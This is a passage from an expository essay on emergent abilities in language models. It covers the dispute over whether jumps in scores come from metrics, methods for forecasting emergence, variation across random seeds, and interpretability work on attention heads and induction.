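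The 92% figure should be compared with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics. If nearly all results used them, nearly all the emergent ones would too, whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BIG-Bench often scores a task by several metrics, and that the others showed no emergence. They also raise the problem of multiple comparisons. About 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give some 88,000 curves (they say a million, apparently by mistake), so a few should look sharp by chance.

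For a more direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models showed a jump in multiple-choice grade. When they re-scored these tasks with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. On a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the model's probability for the right answer, so lower is better. Suppose this probability is 0.40 in a small model, 0.49 in a medium one and 0.51 in a large one. The grades are 0, 0 and 1, while the Brier scores are 0.36, 0.26 and 0.24.

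Finally, they set out to create emergence where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they defined a new metric, the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff, and by that metric the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They produced a similar jump with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly. These experiments show that the choice of metric is enough to produce a jump, but not that it produced any particular jump in a language model.

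Schaeffer and colleagues write that some of the reported emergent abilities of large language models appear to be mirages, and say they are not claiming that these models cannot have any. They had no access to PaLM, or to DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, which supplied several of the original examples.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They wrote that exact match might make gradual improvement look like emergence, and found that the loss improved on all six BIG-Bench tasks they examined while the task scores were still near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete because the loss curves on three tasks had a visible "elbow" at the size where the scores began to rise sharply. Three tasks that required written answers also still showed a jump under BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give partial credit.

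However, partial credit does not make a metric smooth. BLEU multiplies the match rates for sequences of one, two, three and four words, so an answer with no matching four-word sequence scores zero, even if it is a perfect three-word answer. Schaeffer and colleagues showed by simulation that BLEU and one version of ROUGE fall steeply as the error rate per token rises. Their appendix does not cover BLEURT or the elbows.

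### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against pre-training loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size and however much text they were trained on. For most of the tasks, the models did not fall on one line when the scores were plotted against computing power.

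On eight benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. Scores on the other four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in English and in Chinese.

To test whether the metric caused the threshold, Du and colleagues re-scored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the right option and by the Brier score. The threshold remained under both. The first measure is more convincing because the right answers are spread evenly over four options, so a model whose answers don't depend on the question will average 0.25, however confident its predictions are.

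The Brier score lacks this property. Its multiple-choice version adds up the squared errors on all the options, so lower scores are better. A model that always puts its whole probability on option A scores 1.5, while one that always gives each of the four options a quarter scores 0.75. The second looks twice as good, though neither has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues conclude that only scores below 0.75 count as improvement on these two benchmarks, and that the score on neither benchmark fell below 0.75 before the threshold.

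They apply the same reasoning to LaMDA. Assuming that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four re-scored tasks, and the smaller models improved smoothly because they became less confident in wrong answers. That improvement does not show when the ability arrived. If the assumption is right, the LaMDA test is much weaker evidence, but the test on GPT-3's arithmetic is unaffected.

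RACE, a reading test, serves as a control. It has the same multiple-choice form as MMLU, a similar prompt and the same discontinuous metric, yet scores on it rose from the start, so neither the metric nor the format is enough to produce a threshold. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty explains the difference, since RACE supplies the passage containing the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge at the level of a professional exam.

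On this evidence they propose a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This explains how a small model trained on plenty of good data can outperform a large one, as Meta's LLaMA-13B outperformed GPT-3 on MMLU.

Du and colleagues did not re-score GSM8K with a continuous metric, so exact-match scoring could still explain the threshold there. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their training text and tokenizer. Scores also climbed gradually past the threshold, so the evidence supports the flat stretch in Wei and colleagues' account better than it supports a jump.

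### Later evidence

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in small models that learned to recall and continue sequences from earlier in their input. Larger models acquired these abilities after fewer training examples, but models of every size did so at about the same loss.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaced exact match on addition with the loss on the worst token in each answer, which is continuous but still requires every token to be right. The models, trained with different random seeds, still fell into two separate clusters.

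*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether the choice of metric explains abrupt changes during training. On its own suite of tests, performance switched abruptly back and forth, even when the score was the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. Performance on ten common benchmarks stayed stable over the same period. The metric can't explain these switches, but an ability that repeatedly appears and disappears doesn't fit the 2022 definition well either. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, which seems fair, since how suddenly they appear varies with the task.

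### Averages over easy and hard questions

Wu and Lo (2024) compared 56 models in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They used a variant of the Brier score that considers only the probability of the right option, as a share of the total probability of the available options. Performance on questions in Persian, which jumped when measured by accuracy, rose smoothly under this score, but a sharp rise remained on MMLU and multiple-choice arithmetic.

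Wu and Lo then sorted the questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the easiest questions improved, got worse and improved again, while performance on the hardest got worse before it improved. In the smaller models these changes roughly cancelled out, so average performance stayed flat. It rose sharply at about the size where performance on the easy questions began to improve again. Suppose that half the questions are easy and half are hard, and that four models of increasing size score 40, 34, 30 and 55% on the easy ones and 10, 16, 20 and 45% on the hard ones. The average is 25, 25, 25 and 50%, so it doesn't change until the fourth model, although the scores on both halves change with each increase in size.

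One of the hard questions, which asks in which direction heat "doesn't" flow, shows how a larger model can do worse. Small models gave the right option an average probability of 0.18, below the 0.25 expected from guessing, and favoured an option that would be right without the negation. Making that mistake requires some understanding of the question, so a model that only guesses can score higher.

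Part of the pattern may come from how the questions were sorted, though. Wu and Lo called a question easy if the smaller models did well on it, and some of those successes must have come from luck or a shared bias towards certain answers. As models lose that bias, their scores on "easy" questions will fall and their scores on "hard" ones will rise, even if what they know doesn't change. Sorting by human ratings, or by the results of a separate set of models, would help rule this out.

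### When partial success is worthless

The smooth metric is not always the better choice. Wei and colleagues left two tasks, including word unscrambling, out of their comparison of metrics because exact match was the only metric that made sense for those tasks. Edit distance is also a poor measure of arithmetic. If the right answer is 1,000, edit distance rates 9,000 above 999 because 9,000 has only one wrong digit, but most people would rather have 999.

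Many practical tasks are also all-or-nothing. A password with one wrong character doesn't work. If an attack on a computer network has five steps that must all succeed, raising the chance of success at each step from 70% to 90% raises the attacker's overall chance from 17% to 59%. This change matters to the defenders even if nothing sudden happened in the model. An agent that can notice and repair its mistakes will do better than this calculation suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and advise anyone who needs a sharp metric to use enough test questions.

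Exact match can be the right measure of a system's usefulness without showing whether something new has formed inside it. The same applies to tests of higher-order functions. If a theory-of-mind test gives credit only for answering all five questions about a story, a jump in the score may reflect a modest improvement on each question. Also reporting the results for each question, with the probability of each answer where available, would show whether that had happened.

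The same improvement can look very different when measured per answer and per digit. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) scored models on whether the first 15 significant digits of an answer were right. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications right with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning. If errors were independent, this would correspond to a rise in per-digit accuracy from about 88% to 99.85%, or a drop from 1.8 wrong digits per answer to 0.02. The gain is very large for anyone who needs the full answer to be right, but it came from more reasoning at test time rather than a larger model, so it would not count as emergence under the 2022 definition.

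## Emergence as a failure of prediction

The 2022 definition by Wei and colleagues requires both a jump in performance and a failure of prediction. Some researchers require only the failure of prediction, so whether they count an improvement as emergent depends on whether forecasters expected it, regardless of how steep it is.

If emergence is a failure of prediction, whether a capability is emergent depends on who was predicting it, from what evidence and when. A forecaster in 2020 who knew only the exact-match scores of the seven smaller GPT-3 models on three-digit addition is unlikely to have predicted the largest model's score of 80%. A forecaster who also knew how much probability each model gave to each correct digit might have come closer, since exact match can hide steady gains. Today anyone can look up the result, so by this definition it is no longer emergent.

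### Six robots in a circle

*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) argues that emergence always depends on the observer. In its main example, six evenly spaced agents move around a circle at a steady speed, and an onlooker can see only their positions. If the agents are parts of one rigid object, like the ducks on a merry-go-round, nothing emerges. If an outside force carries separate agents around, the emergence is "nominal". It is "weak" if the agents react to each other, for instance if each robot turns one way when it sees another robot ahead and the other way when it doesn't. Two onlookers with different beliefs about the hidden mechanism will classify the same circle differently, and either may reclassify it after learning more.

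Vega and Nowzari conclude that emergence is subjective, but the example supports a weaker claim. Their formal definition of weak emergence requires each agent's motion to depend on what the others do. This is a fact about the robots, so an observer who mistakes a merry-go-round for a swarm is wrong. Vega and Nowzari also report an opposing view, in which the observer's knowledge is irrelevant and an effect that isn't conceptually new relative to the parts is only "resultant", however surprising it is.

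If emergence is defined as failed prediction, whether a behavior is emergent depends on the forecaster as well as the system, so two observers can disagree without either being wrong. Someone who has watched the robots complete one lap can forecast the next, while an engineer who has only read the turning rule may have to simulate it.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the system itself. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined Pythia, a family of openly released language models, with ten random seeds at each size. The same ability appeared at different points in training depending on the seed, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. A forecaster who knows only a model's size and training data can at best give a range for when an ability will appear. Observing the training run provides more evidence, which may help narrow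 that range.

### Recording the forecast first

To turn this definition into a test, a forecaster writes down the evidence, the method and a predicted interval for the score before anyone tests the larger model. The interval should contain the score with a stated probability, such as 90%. If the interval is 30–45% and the model scores 70%, the ability is emergent relative to that forecast. If the model scores 40%, the ability isn't emergent relative to that forecast, even if smaller models scored zero.

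The intervals need checking. No score can fall outside an interval of 0–100%, and an interval that is too narrow will make ordinary results look emergent. Even with perfectly calibrated 90% intervals, about five scores in 46 will fall outside by chance, so a single narrow miss is weak evidence of emergence. The test also can't classify an ability that nobody thought to forecast, and some of the most worrying surprises may be of that kind.

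*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports such a test on very small language models, using induction, the ability to continue a sequence the way it continued earlier in the text. In 30 training runs that differed only in their seeds, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A component that attends to the previous token had formed about 975 steps earlier, so Howe forecast that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after this component formed. Howe published this rule before training new models. Induction appeared within the forecast interval in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetitive text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

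Howe also checked for false alarms by training models that could not learn induction, some of them on text without any repetition. The alarm did not go off except in a language he built so that attending to the previous token was useful for another reason. In that language, it went off in all 10 runs in which induction was impossible. Requiring an early change in behaviour as well removed these false alarms.

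The fixed delay was unreliable too, since halving the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) more than doubled it. Howe replaced it with a proportional rule, which predicts that induction will appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the training step of the alarm. The prediction was correct in all five new runs.

The timing therefore looked random from the set-up alone, but was quite predictable after watching about 84% of the wait. Howe acknowledges that he studied one ability in tiny models, and that researchers already knew which component precedes it. They don't know this for most abilities that worry people. The developer of a very large model also has only one run, and no blocked runs on which to count false alarms.

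### Extrapolating a score

Most forecasters work across model sizes instead. Many of them proceed in two steps, first forecasting a continuous score, such as the log probability of the right answer, and then converting it into accuracy. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the intermediate score. They fitted accuracy Q directly to training computation C:

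−ln Q = A/C^α,

where A and α are constants for each benchmark. If ten times the computation raises accuracy from 5% to 20%, the formula gives 42% after another tenfold increase, where a straight line would give 35%. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores zero.

Researchers at Apple ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and held back those that used the most computation as a test. The held-back models used up to 6.7 times as much computation as the largest model used for fitting. The average prediction error across 12 benchmarks was 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on the GSM8K mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the two-step methods were off by 4 to 5 points and the direct formula by 1.5, apparently because errors in the first step carried over into the second.

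However, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to models at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They can therefore forecast how an ability will grow once it has appeared, but not when it will appear. They also report average errors but not calibrated intervals, so nobody can yet use their forecasts to decide what counts as emergent.

### Measuring very low success rates

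A model may score zero only because it had too few attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let a model answer the same question repeatedly until it had r right answers (r was 1 or 2) or reached a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If it took K attempts to get r right answers, they estimated its success rate as r/K. This method, PassUntil, can detect success rates of around 1 in 100,000.

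If the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, the success rate should be roughly exp(−cN^−α), with c and α constant for each task. Hu and colleagues fitted this curve to the scores of models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. They first fitted one curve to the whole test, then a separate curve to each question.

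| Task | Actual score | Forecast, one curve | Forecast, curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (models trained on code) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Writing code (models trained on code and text) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Questions about dates | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper's advertised deviation of 0.05% is its best result. The question-by-question forecast for the emoji task was 19% too high. The extrapolation was also short, since the target model had 1.6 times the parameters of the largest model used for fitting and, because training text grew in proportion, used about 2.6 times the computation.

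Stopping at the first success (r = 1) also makes the estimate too high on average, because a lucky first attempt counts as a success rate of 100%. If the true rate is 1%, 1/K averages about 4.7%. The relative error grows as success becomes rarer, so it can change the slope of the fitted curve. Waiting for ten successes would reduce the excess to about a tenth of the true rate, but would take far more computation. PassUntil also doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where guessing produces plenty of successes.

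On five of eight tasks that required following unusual patterns in the prompt, success rose faster than the formula predicts. Hu and colleagues call this "accelerated emergence". They considered whether tasks with several steps could explain it, but proved that if each step follows the formula, the hardest step becomes a bottleneck and overall improvement slows. They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a faster-improving one takes over. The evidence is thin, because they showed only that a curve that assumes two mechanisms fits the scores better. Whatever the cause, a forecast made by applying the standard formula to the smallest models would have been too low.

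Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues also used repeated attempts in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025). They forecast the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which makes weak abilities visible. For example, a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. They backtested their forecasts by predicting larger models' results as if those models didn't exist yet. To forecast the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model's results on GSM8K from computation alone, they needed models within a factor of about 100 of its computation, or a factor of about 30 when k was 10,000.

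A formula based on the probability that a model assigns to a written reference solution was more stable. Its constants barely changed even when fitted to models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target, although its forecasts were no more accurate overall. Using the formula before the larger model exists would also require forecasting that probability.

Repeated sampling can also help estimate risks after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small set of test queries to the much larger number a model receives in use. It leaves uncertainty estimates to future work and doesn't cover users whose queries differ in kind from the test queries.

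### Fine-tuning smaller models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took on the hardest case, in which every available model scores at about chance. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples move the threshold further. So they measured the threshold with various amounts of fine-tuning data and extrapolated back to almost none. Their formula is

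score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B, with E(D) = k(ln D)^α + C.

Here L is the pre-training loss and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. The score stays at its floor B until the loss falls below the threshold E(D), then rises linearly with slope A. The other constants come from the fit. Setting D to the number of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt gives the forecast for a model without fine-tuning. Sampling many sets of constants compatible with the data gives a 90% interval.

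Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open model, and compared the forecasts with the thresholds they observed after adding the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four benchmarks, the forecast threshold was within 0.1 of the true one in loss. They then removed the stronger checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked. On MMLU, it worked with models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to show the ability. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on a test of grammatical judgement and 1.9 on a test of common sense. They note that OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, but those abilities had already begun to show in the smaller models.

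Snell and colleagues also forecast when a LLaMA 2 model larger than any that existed would begin to solve the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of them. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with an interval of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require training such a model on the same data.

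The APPS forecast also shows that a tolerance of 0.1 is generous for large models, because a fall in loss of 0.15 corresponds there to growth from 70 to 325 billion parameters. Most of the forecasts on the four benchmarks were retrospective, and they predicted when scores start to rise, not how high they go. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability the model already has.

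### Where forecasts fail

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance got worse, went up and down, showed no clear trend or rose suddenly. The pattern could also depend on who did the experiment. For example, scores on one common-sense test followed a clean trend in one group's models but not in another's.

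The 61% is the share of curves with irregular shapes, not the share of forecasts that fail, and Lourie, Hu and Cho counted even a steep but regular S-curve as irregular. They also limited their conclusion to current practice, which may be at fault. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters under many settings, such as learning rates. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each size, they found no usable scaling law for the loss. With 64 a law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are especially sensitive to their settings, so a researcher who tunes them too little may mistake a flaw in the experiment for unpredictability in the models. Even with good tuning, small errors add up when the forecast reaches far beyond the data.

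Forecasts also go out of date. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training computation fall below, and checked the estimate against later models. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models scoring below the estimate was within 2 percentage points of 98%. On difficult mathematics, too many later models scored above it. They compared earlier and later models only at amounts of computation that both groups covered, so this tested forecasts over time rather than over scale. They warn that a new kind of training could raise the scores models can reach with the same computation.

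Another reason a new architecture is hard to forecast is that most methods need either a family of models of different sizes or scores clearly above chance, and its developer may have neither, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out. The formula of Krajewski and colleagues also covers only pre-training. To forecast a change during reinforcement learning, such as the one in OLMo-3's self-checking, someone would have to extrapolate a measure such as d′ from earlier reinforcement learning checkpoints.

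### If forecasting improves

The main objection to this definition is that an ability could stop being emergent because forecasting improved, even though the model stayed the same. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learned to forecast accuracy from the training histories of other models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard formula. The network would presumably predict some results that the formula missed, and under this definition those results would no longer count as emergent.

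Emergence in this sense is best understood as relative to a forecast. A complete claim must specify the forecaster, the evidence they had and the date. If GPT-3 exceeded a forecast recorded in 2020, that will still be true in 2040, even if better forecasting methods exist by then. A better method only supports a different claim, about a different forecaster. The forecast plays the same role as the comparison class in Butterfield's definition, and leaving it out causes the same confusion.

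Under this definition, calling an ability emergent gives little information about the ability itself. Researchers may have been surprised because they tried 16 settings instead of 256. This hardly matters to people who plan defences, since they mainly need to know how far to trust their own forecasts, but it is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to use emergence to distinguish planning or self-monitoring from other abilities.

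In *Defining emergence*, the computer scientist Kyunghyun Cho calls a jump "weak" and "subjective" if it depends on one choice of scale and score, and stronger if it survives many reasonable transformations of both. A similar test could be applied to forecasts. An ability that exceeds the recorded forecasts of several good methods, all based on well-tuned models, is better evidence of something unusual in the system than an ability that exceeds only one forecast. The tasks with accelerated emergence would be good candidates for this test. A later method might still predict the ability, but until one does, the shared failure of the earlier methods would be a good reason to look for a change inside the model.

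## Emergence as a change inside the network

Krakauer and colleagues require evidence of a new internal organisation before they call anything emergent. Finding such evidence is laborious, but researchers can learn a good deal by training the network more than once before they examine its internals.

### Training the same model two hundred times

Most of the curves in the dispute over jumps show one model per size, but in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds per size. They taught small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds per size. To make this feasible, they had the networks write answers backwards and gave them hints about each digit's position. In a second task, with 250 seeds per size, they trained networks to count through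 sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60.

At many network sizes, the runs fell into two clusters by score. Runs in one cluster had learned a method that worked on longer sums, while runs in the other mostly failed. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and their average score both rose gradually, but the most common score across all runs jumped from low to high at one size.

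An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose every run scores either 0% or 90%, and the share of runs scoring 90% at five increasing model sizes is 10, 30, 40, 60 and 90%. The mean score rises steadily through 9, 27, 36, 54 and 81%, while the most common score is 0% at the first three sizes and 90% at the last two. Someone who trains one model per size has a 53% chance of seeing scores jump once from 0% to 90% and stay there, and the jump could occur between any two consecutive sizes.

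With the same data and settings, Zhao and colleagues could pick some seeds that gave a sharp jump on the counting task and others that gave a nearly straight line. Each point on even a single seed's curve is a separate draw, because the starting weights that seed 93, for example, produces in a small network have no meaningful relation to those it produces in a larger one.

All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the clusters, since they remained when each answer was scored by the loss on its worst token or by the lowest probability given to any correct token. On the counting task, the failing cluster was more spread out under the worst-token loss.

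There was a real threshold, which Zhao and colleagues call the minimum capacity for the task, but it occurred at a small network size. On addition, highly successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer. On counting, one-layer networks were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on but failed at length 60, however wide they were. Most runs did not succeed until the networks were larger than the minimum, so a single run per size would usually have put the threshold too high.

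The clusters can also make larger models look worse. As the counting networks grew wider, their mean score first fell, because fewer runs succeeded, and then rose. The mean among successful runs improved throughout. Wu and Lo also found a U-shaped curve, but theirs arose because scores on easy questions changed direction.

### From toy tasks to language

Training a large language model 200 times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with models from the openly released Qwen2.5 family and replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They then continued training the whole model on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions in the style of the MMLU exam. They made 80 such copies of the half-billion-parameter model for each mixture.

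When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near 0%. When they made up 10%, one cluster of copies stayed near 0% and another scored at least 25%, which is the score expected from guessing. When they made up more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. The version with 1.5 billion parameters already did so reliably when exam questions made up 10% of the mixture.

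The two clusters at 10% also appeared in the exam loss. Hartigan's dip test, which measures the largest gap between an observed distribution and the best-fitting distribution with one peak, gave p < 0.001. The ordinary training loss of the 80 copies formed one smooth peak, so the split was specific to the exam, not a general difference in quality.

This is weaker evidence than 80 full training runs would be, because the lower layers of every copy came from the same pre-trained model and the copies therefore shared most of their knowledge. They differed largely in whether they produced a valid answer at all, since even a model with no relevant knowledge gets 25% by naming options at random. The experiment shows that relearning an answer format can succeed or fail by chance, but leaves open whether the knowledge behind the answers would also split into clusters.

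A grammar test comes closer to showing a difference in what the network has learned. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary verb, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The researchers then tested the models on sentences where the two rules give different questions. With one of the data mixtures, the scores of three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70%. Most six-layer models trained on the same mixture scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

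A model that scores 0% here has consistently applied the wrong rule, which the three-layer models could not do. Increasing the models' size made them apply rules more consistently but did not determine which rule they learned.

### What this does to the dispute over jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that a smoother metric removes many jumps. It doesn't remove these, because in a given run the model either learns the method for long sums or doesn't. The results also fit poorly with Wei and colleagues' definition, which treats an ability as present above some size and absent below it. At many sizes the ability is present in some runs and absent in others, and size affects how likely it is to be present.

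Forecasters would then need to predict both the chance that a run succeeds and its score if it does. A forecast of the mean could be accurate and still be far from the score of every actual run, as in the invented example, where no model scores 36%.

It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary language models. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found language modelling largely stable, with some exceptions. The two findings are compatible because a benchmark averages over many questions, so differences on single abilities can cancel out. Most of the tests with two clusters also required a step beyond the training data, where runs have more room to diverge. Still, researchers who see a jump in one run of a large model can't assume that the seed caused it.

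### Attention, and how to transplant it

Researchers also compared Pythia runs with different seeds to find out what the successful runs have that the failed ones lack. Following their work requires some knowledge of how a transformer moves information.

A transformer holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in its input, and its layers update these vectors one after another. Much of the calculation handles each token separately. Attention heads carry information between tokens. For token i, a head computes a "query" vector qᵢ, compares it with a "key" vector kⱼ for each token j up to i, and turns the matches into weights:

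aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d).

d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, m runs over the same tokens as j, and the weights for each i add up to 1. The head's output for token i is Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where the "value" vⱼ is a vector computed from token j. The full table of weights, called the head's attention pattern, determines which tokens the head gets information from, and the value vectors contain that information.

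In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues tested Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on four small tasks: completing a repeated string, completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and naming the right person in a sentence about Mary and John. They counted an ability as present when the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

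By the end of training, all ten 160-million-parameter models and all ten 410-million-parameter models showed the ability on the repeated string, but some smaller models did not. Larger models acquired it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

That probability is a continuous measure, but it can make a steady improvement look like a late surge. If the loss on a token falls in equal steps from 6 to 4 to 2 to 0, its probability rises from 0.2% to 1.8% to 13.5% to 100%. Plotting the loss as well would show how much of the surge comes from measuring probability instead of loss.

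The stronger evidence comes from patching, which means copying part of one network's internal activity into another while it runs. It went as follows:

1. Take the first checkpoint that has the ability and the one just before it.
2. Run the later checkpoint on the prompt and record the attention pattern of one head.
3. Run the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, but force that head to use the recorded pattern with its own values.
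4. Measure how much the probability of the correct token rises.
5. Repeat this for every head, and then patch the 16 heads with the largest effects together.

Patching the heads together recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. The earlier model could already make use of the right information, and what it mostly lacked was the pattern for finding it. No single head was enough. To complete a repeated string, for instance, one head has to attend to the previous token and another has to find and copy what came next last time. (Whether such heads carry information jointly that neither carries alone is a question about synergy.)

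Baherwani and colleagues excluded heads that had only learned to attend more to the first token, a common pattern in transformers not obviously related to the task. They also checked whether different prompts for the same task led to the same heads. In the largest models, an average of 23% of the distinct heads in two sets of 16 appeared in both sets, compared with about 5% expected by chance. But the overlap varied from 46% in one run to 7% in another, where the chance level was also about 5%. In the run with 7% overlap, at least, the selection of heads may depend more on the prompt than on the task.

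Patching probably also makes the change look more local than it was. A head's attention pattern depends on the layers below it, so a pattern recorded from the later model also reflects what those layers had learned. With patching, the ability appeared only one checkpoint earlier, usually 1,000 steps in a training run of 143,000. The experiment identifies only the last of the changes the ability required.

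### Why a pattern might arrive suddenly

To study why attention patterns form suddenly after a long delay, Baherwani and colleagues built a task for which they knew the correct pattern. The input is 16 random bits. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1, and the network has to learn which three. The network's loss stayed flat for long stretches and fell in steps. One drop came when two attention heads together came to attend to the three bits that determine one output bit.

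The structure of the task helps explain the steps. A head that has found two of the three bits still can't predict the answer better than a coin toss, so partial success barely improves its performance. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight, and patterns that used about half the bits were indeed the hardest to learn. With eight bits, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps, but it learned the task in under 1,000 when the experimenters nudged its attention towards the right bits.

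Longer inputs had a similar effect. Another task used a simple pattern in which each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. With rows of 512 cells, no network made progress within 10,000 training steps unless the experimenters guided its attention. Adding attention heads helped on both tasks, perhaps because each head searches separately. That would explain why larger language models acquire these abilities sooner, and why chance plays a part.

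However, the patterns in these tasks depend on fixed positions, unlike patterns in language, which depend mostly on content. All the Pythia models also had fewer than a billion parameters and performed very simple tasks. These results are not enough to assume that self-monitoring emerges in the same way as string-copying.

### Changes that come before the score

The idea that a sudden ability might depend on a particular mechanism goes back to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They underlie the ability whose arrival Howe forecast. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount how Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads formed within a short window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the models became much better at using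 earlier context, which Olsson and colleagues measured by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. The overall loss showed only a small bump.

Two changes can coincide without one causing the other, and disabling an induction head in a finished model would show only that the model relies on it now. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that each key included information about the previous token, which let an induction head form within a single layer. One-layer models then gained an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never developed, and in deeper models the change came earlier. These results link induction heads to the first appearance of the ability, and very few studies include evidence of this kind.

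Grokking shows a wider gap between internal change and measured performance. A small network that learns addition on a clock face (where 9 + 5 = 2) soon gets every training example right, while its accuracy on new sums stays near chance. Much later, that accuracy rises sharply. Researchers analysed the trained network and found that it used trigonometric identities, in effect treating numbers as angles and adding them by rotation. They then measured how much of this method was present at earlier checkpoints. It had developed gradually, alongside the memorised answers, throughout the period when accuracy on new sums was flat. That accuracy rose once the general method became dominant and the network lost the memorised answers.

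A sharp rise in the score is compatible with gradual change inside the network. Barez and colleagues mention a similar result for induction, in which many heads improved gradually and their combined effect produced a sharp transition. If emergence is defined by internal change, how abruptly the score rises is poor evidence for or against emergence. For example, the network's method for adding on a clock face was new compared with memorisation, however slowly it formed.

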